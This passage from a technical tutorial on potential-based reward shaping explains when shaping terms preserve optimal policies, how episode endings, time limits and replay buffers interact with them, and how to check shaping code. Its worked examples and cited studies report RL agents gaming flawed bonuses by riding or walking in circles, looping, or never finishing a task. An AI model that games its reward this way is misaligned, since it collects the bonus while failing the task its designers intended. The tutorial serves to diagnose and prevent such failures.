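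Even a little uncertainty about the dynamics makes the condition on R(s,a) very restrictive. Suppose a designer knows the layout of a grid but not where the walls are, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. If the current square has potential 0, the square to the right has potential 5, and the discount factor is 0.9, the shaping term for moving right is 4.5 if the way is open and 0 if there is a wall. A state-action reward of 4.5 for this move would give an agent a discounted return of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 for pushing against a wall forever.

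If there could be a wall between any two neighbouring squares, all neighbouring squares must have the same potential, so the potential is constant across a connected grid. Other kinds of bonus don't help, because Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based terms are the only safe bounded ones for a list like this. The designer can therefore put no more guidance into a state-action reward than someone who knows nothing about the dynamics.

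### Linked states

A state reward is harder to fit, because it can't depend on the action either. It can hold the shaping term exactly when, for each state s, all the possible next states (the *successors* of s) have the same potential. If that potential is c(s), the shaping term is γc(s) − Φ(s), which depends only on s.

Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to both of them, or if a chain of such links connects them. Linked states must have equal potentials. If all states are linked, the potential is constant, and a state reward can hold only a constant shaping term. Fu and colleagues call the requirement that all states be linked the *decomposability condition*. They use it in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method for learning a reward from demonstrations.

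To check the condition, a designer can put each state in its own group and then, for each state, merge the groups that contain its successors. States in the same final group must share a potential, but each group can have a different one. For the docking robot, the hall leads to the hall or the doorway, and the doorway leads to the doorway or the dock, so all three states end up in one group. The dock is terminal and has potential 0, so the hall and doorway must also have potential 0.

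Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds that the argument fixes the potential only at states the agent can enter. A starting state that the agent can never return to may have any potential. That potential changes the first step's reward by the same amount for every action, so it gives the agent no guidance.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the simplest exception to the linked-states condition, a forced cycle between two states. State A always leads to B and B always leads to A, so no state leads to both. If A has potential 0, B has potential 10 and γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 9 for every step from A and −10 for every step from B. It therefore depends only on the current state, even though the potential is not constant. Starting from A, the discounted shaping terms add up to 9 − 0.9 · 10 + 0.81 · 9 − … = 0, as the telescoping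 sum requires. The agent has no choices in this cycle, so shaping cannot affect its behavior.

The *Primer* also describes a grid coloured like a chessboard, where the agent must move to a neighbouring square on every step. Every move changes the colour the agent is on, so squares link only to squares of the same colour. White squares can then have one potential and black squares another, but every trajectory from a given square collects the same alternating shaping rewards. If the agent can stay put on even one square, that square leads both to itself and to its neighbours of the other colour, which links the two colours on a connected board. In most grid tasks, the agent stays put when it walks into a wall, so this exception is rare in practice.

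In larger problems, a potential that fits a state reward may give the agent some guidance, but only after a delay. Since all the successors of a state have the same potential, the shaping reward on a step cannot depend on the action taken on that step. Suppose the agent can choose between two corridors, one leading to a good room and the other to a bad one. The corridors must have the same potential, so the agent gets the same shaping reward for entering either. It gets a shaping reward that depends on its choice only when it leaves the corridor.

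### Linked states when the term is an average

So far, the state reward had to match the shaping term on every possible transition. A designer who knows the exact transition probabilities may accept a match on average. A state reward can then hold the term if, in each state, all actions give the same expected next potential, which is still a strict condition. The three-state example fails it because the average term in A is 6.75 for action a and 4.5 for action b, and a state reward gives A only one value.

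In some environments, though, a non-constant potential meets the condition even when all states are linked. Suppose that in each of A, B and C the agent can either go to B or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal chance. Every state can lead to all three, so all are linked. With potentials of 0, 5 and 10, the expected next potential is 5 for both actions. The averaged shaping term is therefore 4.5 − Φ(s), a state reward of 4.5 in A, −0.5 in B and −5.5 in C. Adding it doesn't change how policies rank. After the first step, an agent that always chooses B receives −0.5 per step, and one that always gambles receives (4.5 − 5.5) / 2 = −0.5 per step on average.

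This example shows a gap in the proof by Fu and colleagues. Their equation contains the expected potential of the next state, and they infer from it that all successors have the same potential. This follows when the dynamics are deterministic but not when they are random. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise points to cases that meet the linked-states condition but still allow a non-constant potential, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead. Kang proves the result only for deterministic dynamics and notes that random transitions need a further condition.

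For the averaged shaping term, the condition follows from comparing actions. For any two actions a and b in the same state, the potential must satisfy

Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] Φ(s') = 0,

where the sum runs over next states. Constant potentials always satisfy these equations. They are the only solutions exactly when |S| − 1 of the equations are independent, where |S| is the number of states. In the example, all three states give the same equation, Φ(B) = 0.5 · Φ(A) + 0.5 · Φ(C), and two independent ones would be needed. If the agent could also go straight to C from any one state, this would add Φ(C) = Φ(B), and the potential would have to be constant.

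This exception also depends on exact probabilities. If the gamble leads to A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, its expected next potential is 6 instead of 5, and the same state reward is no longer a shaping term.

### When the state is the full history

In some environments, the state includes everything that has happened. The main example is text generation by a language model, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual formulation, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The dynamics are deterministic, and the discount factor is 1.

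A state-action reward can therefore hold any shaping term. Suppose the prompt is a sum whose answer is 5, and the potential estimates the chance that the finished answer will be correct. The potential is 0.6 after the prompt, 0.9 after the model writes "5" and 0.1 after it writes "6" instead. It is 0 at the end of the text, which *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists as a requirement for shaping with potentials on histories. Writing "5" then earns 0.3 and ending the text earns −0.9, while writing "6" earns −0.5 and ending the text earns −0.1. Both sequences total −0.6, the negative of the prompt's potential.

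A reward that depends only on the arrival state, R(s'), can hold the same shaping term, because the new text s' contains the previous text s. The reward function deletes the last token of s' to recover s, then computes Φ(s') − Φ(s). In general, R(s') can hold the term only if all states that can lead to s' have the same potential. Each text has only one possible previous state, so it always meets this condition.

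This depends on how the states represent finished texts and texts that outgrow the context window. *Baselines and Score Centering* sends the process to an absorbing state when the model ends its text. If all texts share one absorbing state, the next state on the last step does not contain the text, so an arrival-state reward cannot subtract the right potential. The end state has to keep the finished text, and the reward has to stop once the text is complete. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the state as a context window with a fixed number of token positions. If a system drops the oldest tokens when the window is full, the new state no longer contains all of the old one. Neither problem affects a state-action reward.

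A state reward still can't hold the shaping term in general, because all successors of a state would need the same potential. The model can end its text after any token, so every unfinished text has the end of the text, with potential 0, among its successors. All its other successors must then have potential 0 too, which leaves only the prompt's potential free.

The dynamics can stop being deterministic when something other than the model adds to the text. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) defines the state as the tokens so far specifically for tasks without an external environment, such as machine translation. A model that writes software may run a set of tests and read the result before it continues, so its next state consists of the history, its action and the result. A state-action reward can still hold the shaping term if the history and action determine the result, as with a calculator, but not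 if the result is unpredictable.

Suppose the potential is 0.5 before the tests, 0.9 if they pass and 0.3 if they fail. The shaping term is then 0.4 or −0.2, but a state-action reward has to give the same number in both cases. The average is 0.1 if the tests pass half the time and 0.34 if they pass nine times in ten. The designer would have to know this probability for every history and action, and revise it whenever the tool or the users changed.

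The averaged number would also distort comparisons between single attempts. Suppose the model finishes right after the tests. With the average of 0.1 stored, an attempt whose tests pass receives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in shaping reward, and one whose tests fail receives 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The original term gives both −0.5. Many current training methods for language models score each attempt against others at the same task, so the difference of 0.6 in favour of the attempt whose tests failed would add noise to that comparison.

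An arrival-state reward can still hold the shaping term after an unpredictable reply if the history marks where each turn begins, because the next state contains both the reply and the earlier history. This no longer works when a system shortens the history. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It estimates a potential for each observation, such as arriving at a closed cabinet, and treats two visits as the same state if the current observation is identical. An agent can arrive at the same cabinet from many places, so the new observation does not reveal the previous one. *PGPO* therefore computes the potential difference from the observations before and after each step.

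## Writing the shaping term into a transition reward

A reward function that receives s and s' can include the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in every environment, so its designer doesn't need to know the dynamics. The code may also need other inputs, depending on the kind of potential.

| Potential | Shaping term | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(s), task never ends | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | s, s' |
| Φ(s), task can end | the same, with Φ(s') = 0 if the task has ended | s, s', an end-of-episode flag |
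| Φ(s,t), changes over time | γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t) | s, s' and the time at both ends |
| Φ(s,a), depends on the action | γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) | s, a, s' and the next action a' |

In every row, γ must be the agent's discount factor. A reward for plain progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), exceeds the correct term by (1 − γ)Φ(s'), and the agent can collect this excess repeatedly by staying where the potential is high.

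If docking earns 5 instead of 11, adding plain progress changes the best policy for the docking robot with potentials of 2 in the hall, 6 in the doorway and 0 in the dock. Without shaping, always driving from the doorway is worth 2.5 / 0.55 ≈ 4.5 and waiting there forever is worth 0. With plain progress added, waiting is still worth 0, but driving is worth (2.5 − 3) / 0.55 ≈ −0.9 because the robot loses 6 when it docks, so the best policy is never to dock. The correct term subtracts 0.6 for each step of waiting, a discounted total of 6, and driving stays ahead by 4.5.

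### Where an episode ends

The term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the telescoping sum vanishes over an infinite horizon, but not in an episode that ends after T steps. The agent influences both where and when an episode ends.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of terminal states to zero prevents this, because the last shaping reward is then −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent had built up.

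Two alternatives to this rule fail. If the last step has no shaping reward, the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the total, as Grześ points out about an earlier proposal. If all terminal states have the same non-zero potential c, the term γ^T c remains, and it depends on the episode's length T. When c is positive and γ is below 1, the agent gains by ending the episode early.

A time limit is different from a real ending. Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one, although the task could have continued. A robot waiting in the doorway when the episode stops could still have docked on the next step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat such a stop as a real ending.

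The mistake matters because many learners *bootstrap*: they estimate the value of a step as its reward plus γ times their estimate of the next state's value. At a real ending no more reward follows, so the estimate is the step's reward alone. At a time limit the learner should still add the estimate for the next state. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of legged robots, found that doing so raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground.

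The shaping code has to treat the stop the same way the learner does. Suppose the original robot, which earns 11 for docking, waits in the doorway and the time limit stops it right afterward. The shaped value of the doorway is 10 − 6 = 4, so the learner can compute four different targets for that step.

| | Learner adds 0.9 · 4 for the next state | Learner adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Code keeps Φ(s') = 6 | −0.6 + 3.6 = 3 | −0.6 |
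| Code sets Φ(s') = 0 | −6 + 3.6 = −2.4 | −6 |

The correct shaped value of waiting is 9 − 6 = 3, which the learner gets only if it bootstraps and the code keeps the next state's potential. The target of −6 is at least consistent, since it is the unshaped target of 0 minus the doorway's potential. The other two targets are off by γΦ(s') = 5.4. The code should therefore set the next state's potential to zero on exactly those steps where the learner counts no value after the step.

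This resolves an apparent disagreement about time limits. Grześ counts a stop after a fixed number of steps as an ending and sets the potential to zero there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) does the same, while *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the potential. Each choice is right for a different learner, but if the task itself has no deadline, it is better to keep the potential and bootstrap.

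If the deadline is part of the task, reaching it ends the task, so the potential there should be zero. The agent then needs to know how much time is left. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with that information learned to jump forward just before the deadline to gain distance.

### Potentials that change during training

A program may improve its potential while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the code evaluates each state's potential when the agent arrives there and keeps that value until the agent leaves. Apart from the discount, the code then subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on entering. The terms cancel as before, and the return shifts by −Φ(s₀,t₀).

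The code should store Φ(s',t') and subtract the stored value on the next step. Suppose the robot enters the doorway when its potential is 6, and an update then raises it to 8. If the robot docks on its next step, the shaping should total 3.4 − 0.9 · 6 = −2. If the code looks up the doorway's potential again, the total is 3.4 − 0.9 · 8 = −3.8, which is 1.8 lower only because the robot was in the doorway during the update.

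Some learners store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer keeps old shaping rewards after the potential is updated, the learner may combine a shaping reward for entering a state, computed with one potential, with a shaping reward for leaving it, computed with another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids this by recomputing every shaping reward in the buffer after each update. This requires the buffer to store the original reward separately, along with the potential's inputs.

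Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. On each step, they assigned a new random potential to the state the agent entered, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and that state's distance from the goal. The second kind tends to draw the agent away from the goal, and neither kind converges. The agents took longer to learn than an agent without shaping, but still found the 41-step route.

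A potential can also depend on everything that has happened so far. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses this to add bonuses for novelty or surprise without changing which policies are optimal. Any series of bonuses can be written as shaping terms by setting the potential at step t, counting from 0, to the discounted total of the bonuses so far, divided by γ^t. Because the potential must be zero at the end, the shaping term on the last step must cancel the discounted total of the earlier bonuses. If γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, the shaping term on the third step must be −1.9 / 0.81 ≈ −2.35. Code that computes these terms needs a running total of the discounted bonuses as well as the end-of-episode flag.

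### Potentials that depend on the action

A designer may want to recommend actions instead of states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced potentials of the form Φ(s,a) for this purpose. Because the shaping term contains the next action, the program can compute it only after the agent chooses that action.

The terms still cancel along a trajectory, but what remains depends on the first action:

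Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q' can therefore choose wrongly. In the hall, driving is worth 9 and waiting 8.1. If the designer recommends driving by giving it a potential of 5 and waiting a potential of 0, the shaped values are 4 and 8.1, and the agent waits. To choose correctly, it has to pick the action with the highest Q'(s,a) + Φ(s,a), which restores the original values of 9 and 8.1.

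In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues let such a potential change over time so that a designer could supply any extra reward as advice. Their program learns a potential from the negative of the advice until the shaping term equals the advice on average. They argued that the agent needs to add back only the initial potential, so it adds nothing if the potential starts at zero. In a 20-by-20 grid, their agent learned faster than an unshaped one, while an agent that received the same advice as a plain bonus got stuck in a loop.

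The general guarantee doesn't hold, however. Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method can change the optimal policy. This is because, by the telescoping sum, the shift from time t onwards is −Φ(s,a,t), the current potential rather than the initial one. Suppose the advice is a reward of 2 for waiting in the doorway. If the robot always waits there, the learned potential of waiting settles at −2 / 0.1 = −20, and the shaping term is 0.9 · (−20) + 20 = 2 on every step. The robot receives the whole bonus, so it may never dock.

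### Checking the code

When γ is below 1, a designer can recover the potential from the shaping code alone. For a step from s back to s, the shaping term is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), so

Φ(s) = −F(s,a,s) / (1 − γ).

This is useful when someone else wrote the code or when the term is the difference between two reward functions. The check has three steps:

1. Call F(s,a,s) for each state with several actions. The results should not depend on the action. Divide by −(1 − γ) to get Φ(s).
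2. Confirm that the potential is zero in every terminal state.
3. For every other pair of states, compute γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and compare it with F(s,a,s').

For the robot, F is −0.2 for staying in the hall and −0.6 for staying in the doorway, which gives potentials of 2 and 6. Moving from the hall to the doorway should then give 0.9 · 6 − 2 = 3.4, and it does. With plain progress, every self-transition gives 0, so the recovered potentials are all 0. Moving from the hall to the doorway should then also give 0, but the code returns 4, which exposes the error.

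The designer can call the function on a self-transition even if the environment never allows one. Someone who has only recorded steps can use a loop instead. If the discounted shaping terms around a loop of k steps from s back to s sum to L, then Φ(s) = −L / (1 − γ^k). In the three-state example, moving from B to C and back gives L = 4 + 0.9 · (−5.5) = −0.95, so Φ(B) = 0.95 / 0.19 = 5.

With γ = 1, self-transitions should all give 0, so they can't be used to determine the potential. The designer can instead use a step into a terminal state, for which the term should be −Φ(s). When γ is close to but less than 1, dividing by 1 − γ magnifies rounding errors (by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99), so the comparison needs some tolerance.

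These calls test the formula but not the training program around it. A second check is to add up the discounted shaping rewards in each recorded episode. For a fixed potential on states, the total should be −Φ(s₀) if the episode reached a terminal state and γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) if a time limit stopped it. The common errors show up as follows.

| Error | In the transition check | In recorded episodes or behaviour |
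|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | Recovered potentials do not reproduce the other transitions | If the discount is too high, the agent lingers where the potential is high and positive |
| Non-zero terminal potential | Step 2 fails | Totals are off by γ^T Φ(s_T), and the agent may prefer the wrong ending |
| Potential zeroed at a time limit while the learner bootstraps | Nothing | Value estimates for the last step are off by γΦ(s') |
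| One potential on entering a state and another on leaving it | Step 3 fails if both are fixed; otherwise perhaps nothing | Totals differ between episodes with the same start |
| Action potential not added back | Nothing, if the term itself is right | The agent avoids the recommended actions |

Processing the rewards afterwards can also break the cancellation. For example, if a program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the robot's shaped rewards of 3.4 for reaching the doorway and 5 for docking both become 1. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation (rescaling rewards during training), replay buffers and bootstrapping among the things that guarantees for changing potentials depend on.

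### What correct shaping does to learning speed

Shaping can pass all these checks and still slow learning down. The theorem compares policies by their expected returns, whereas a learner works from single rewards and its own unfinished estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar make the connection precise for learners that use the error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

If the shaped learner's estimate is exactly V − Φ, its error on every step is the same as without shaping. Shaping therefore affects such a learner only until its estimates include the −Φ offset, and that effect can be good or bad.

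Their experiments used an agent that sees only a small part of a 9-by-9 grid. It must pass through the single opening in a wall or a line of lava, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward. They compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps. The scores below are average success over all of training, so an agent that learns faster scores higher.

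| Task and size of view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the opening. The evidence is stronger for the smaller view (p = 0.007) than for the larger one (p = 0.0499). In the wall task, unshaped agents already did well. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning in that task (p = 0.002), and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. The average for the shortest-path potential was much lower than without shaping, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

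The same study tested a bonus that rewards progress towards the goal but doesn't penalize moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. An agent can collect the bonus by moving back and forth, so the optimal policy may change, which is a different failure from slow learning.

Correct shaping also led to more deaths in the lava. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% for the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the potential at any ending must be zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore brought a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward brought about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same discounted shaping, so lava is never the best choice.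 But a new agent hasn't learned this yet, and on a real machine those early deaths could be expensive.

A negative potential also gives the agent a small positive reward for each step it stands still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this caused the three failed runs, in which the agent looped until the time limit. They added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to learn V − Φ, because the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole grid.

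Müller and Kudenko had studied such shifts in more detail. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps an estimate for each action and moves it towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. If every estimate starts at the same value q, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. An action that takes the agent in the right direction can therefore end up with a lower estimate than actions the agent has never tried. To correct for this, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for each step between non-terminal states. They choose b = (1 − γ)q − r, where r is the usual reward per step.

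One experiment used a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the formula gives b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, although every version used the same ranking of states.

When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the matching shift made some runs learn very quickly and others not at all. With q = 0, b is 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Because the code set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal, the agent received a shaping reward of about 20 wherever the episode was cut off. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off. Keeping the potential at the time limit and bootstrapping there would have removed that reward.

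The effect also appears with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1, only agents with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1 reliably solved the task, and b = 1 produced the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with positive b hardly learned.

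Errors in the potential affect how long learning takes more than they affect the final policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents a way to learn a potential from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. In one test, the experimenters replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained a simulated robot arm to open a door. Learning improved once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, the agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained without shaping, but they learned the task even when every judgement was wrong.

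Potential differences can help language-model agents even without the guarantee of policy invariance. Zheng and colleagues estimate the potential of an observation as the average return of all attempts that passed through it. They standardise the potential differences among actions taken from the same observation, then add them to another measure of how good each action was, rather than to the reward. They also give the differences less weight on tasks where the model already succeeds often. After this rescaling, the differences no longer cancel along a trajectory, and they state that their method lacks the policy invariance of shaping.

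On familiar household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 93.0% of the time with the full method and 89.7% without the potential signal. With the potential signal at full weight on every task, success fell to 87.6%. On unfamiliar tasks, the full method reached 88.7%, below the 90.2% of a competing method that uses no potential differences. The weighting therefore has to be tested on each kind of task, because no theorem guarantees that a wrong weighting will preserve the optimal policy.

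## Adding guidance when the reward cannot see the next state

Many training programs pass only the current state and action to the reward function. This is normal in robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) notes that most robot-learning studies use reward terms that depend only on the state or only on the action. A designer who wants to add guidance to such a reward may be tempted to add a sensible potential directly, as a bonus for being in a good state.

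### A bonus for being close to the goal

Suppose an agent is in state B, one step from the end of its task. It can finish, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives nothing and leaves it in B. The discount factor is 0.9. Because B is a good state to be in, the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every step that starts there.

| | Finish at once | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|
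| True reward alone | 10 | 0 |
| With a bonus of 2 per step in B | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |
| With shaping, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ = 0 at the end | 10 − 2 = 8 | −0.2 / 0.1 = −2 |

With the bonus, the agent gets the highest return by never finishing. The shaping term lowers the returns from finishing and from never finishing by the same amount, 2, which is the potential of B, so finishing still returns 10 more.

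The size of the bonus matters. If the bonus is x and the agent waits k steps before it finishes, its return is

10x + (10 − 9x) · 0.9ᵏ.

When x is below 10/9, the bracket is positive and each step of waiting lowers the return, but above 10/9 each step raises it, so delaying the finish by another step is always better. A bonus just below this limit keeps the right policy but makes it harder to learn. With x = 1, waiting one step lowers the return by only 0.1, compared with 1 when there is no bonus, so the learner needs much more precise estimates to tell the two actions apart.

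For a final reward of G, the limit is G(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, that is about 1% of G, so even a small bonus can stop the agent from collecting the final reward. Every other non-constant state bonus also changes the optimal policy in some task.

### Rewarding movement

A bonus that depends on both s and s' can still change the optimal policy. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, as a potential difference would have.

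Suppose the agent gets 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres far from the goal, each lap brings it about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away again, so it earns about 60 per lap without making net progress. A potential difference would subtract about 60 over the second half of the lap. The missing penalty explains why their agent rode in circles around its starting point.

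Checking self-transitions in shaping code exposes the error, because standing still earns nothing while moving closer earns a reward. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based.

Klassen shows the repair on the small undiscounted task in which each step gives a reward of −1, plus a bonus of 3 if it goes right. The four positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step to the left now gets a penalty of 3. Going right and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added guidance. The goal also has a potential of 9, which is harmless here because the task has no discounting and only one ending.

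### When language models write the bonus

Designers now often ask a language model to write the reward code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of small grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. The code received the observation, the action, the environment's own reward, flags for the end of an episode, and storage that persisted between steps. It could therefore have saved the last potential and computed a correct difference, but it was not required to. Wang and colleagues state that the generated rewards carry no guarantee of policy invariance.

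One generated reward function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. The discount factor was 0.99, so 69 steps forward had a higher discounted return than immediately reaching a goal worth 1.

The table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. For the "revised" column, the model could rewrite its code up to three times after receiving results from short training runs.

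| Task | No shaping | Model's first version | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key in a corridor of rooms) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (cross lava through a gap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in one of four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

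The bonuses helped a great deal where an unshaped agent almost never reached the goal, and hurt where it already reached the goal fairly often. The results also depended heavily on which function happened to be generated. On DoorKey 8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across generated functions, but only 0.3 across repeated training runs with the same function.

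These results come from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short prompt. When Wang and colleagues described the interface fully and listed common mistakes, first versions by Claude Opus 5 reached success rates of 91.1% on DoorKey 8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and those by DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% and 62.7%. Better prompts and models therefore produce more useful bonuses. However, success rate measures only how often the agent finishes, and an agent can finish reliably by a suboptimal route.

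Their program raised an alarm when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. This catches agents that walk in circles, but it also gives false alarms. In small reruns on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the alarm. On two simulated walking and running tasks, which have no definition of success, the alarm went off in every round and led the model to delete useful parts of the reward.

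*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus in the game Connect Four, using a language model to score each move from only the observation, the action and the player. The next position an agent faces also depends on its opponent's reply, so a bonus with these inputs cannot represent a potential difference in general. Agents trained with and without the bonus each won 133 of 200 games. However, the program looked up the scores in a fixed table, and in the first batch of runs only 34% of lookups during training found an entry, so many scores never reached the learner.

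In a separate test with a bonus computed by fixed rules, agents won 46.7% of their games, compared with 57.2% for agents rewarded only for the result of the game. Reversing the sign of the bonus reduced the win rate to 2.8%. The agents clearly responded to the bonus, but it did not help them. With only three training runs per version, the gap between 46.7% and 57.2% is weak evidence that the bonus hurt.

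People make similar mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

### Using the model's judgement as a potential

A safer method is to have the language model rate how good a state is and use ordinary code to compute the shaping term from that rating. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose this in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* for agents that follow a list of subgoals. The model rates progress towards the current subgoal g from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s,g) is a multiple of this score. They argue that wrong scores can then slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

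However, their algorithm has two gaps. The first occurs at the end of an episode, where the code never removes the discounted potential of the terminal state. In their numerical check, a potential of 1 in every state lowers the optimal value from 0.9 to 0.71. With a terminal potential of zero, the telescoping sum would give 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the terminal state's discounted potential. This leftover term did not change the best policy in that small example, but it could in a task with several endings.

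The second gap is that the published term, γΦ(s',g) − Φ(s,g), uses the old subgoal on both sides. Suppose the agent picks up a key, and the resulting state has a potential of 1 for the subgoal "get the key" but only 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The code adds a potential of 1 on arrival and subtracts only 0.2 on the next step. The remaining 0.8 is an ordinary bonus for completing a subgoal, and the agent could collect it repeatedly if the planner set the same subgoal again. The correct term is γΦ(s',g') − Φ(s,g), where g' is the subgoal after the step. In such a system, the subgoal is part of the state, so the reward must depend on the next subgoal as well as the next position.

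Hounwanou and colleagues turned shaping off in their training run because scoring would have taken about two model calls per step. The run therefore did not test whether these potentials speed up learning.

### Ways to add the guidance

A designer whose reward function does not receive the next state has several options.

| Option | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reward the next state | The program must also pass an end-of-episode flag | Shaping totals differ between finished episodes with the same start |
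| Record the previous state in the current one | More states, and guidance arrives a step late | The last shaping payment is missing |
| Start the action values at the potential | Exact only for a table of values | Values change in states the agent has not visited |
| Store the average shaping term | Needs known, fixed dynamics | Recorded averages drift away from the stored ones |
| Use no shaping | May need much more training | The agent never reaches the reward |

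**Widening the reward function's signature** to include the next state is usually the easiest option. Most learners already receive the next state because they use it to update their estimates. The designer can leave the original reward function unchanged and add the shaping term in the code that passes rewards to the learner, as Hounwanou and colleagues do in their implementation.

Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, using three terms to encourage an upright body, a steady height and symmetrical legs. They compared adding these terms as direct bonuses with using them as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but the results depended much less on how the terms were scaled, which made the terms easier to tune.

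They also left the discount factor out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it, so their version did not strictly preserve the optimal policy. With the learner's discount factor of 0.99, the omission amounts to adding a direct bonus with a weight of 0.01. In the version with direct bonuses, the term for an upright body had a weight of 5, 500 times as large.

### Recording the previous state

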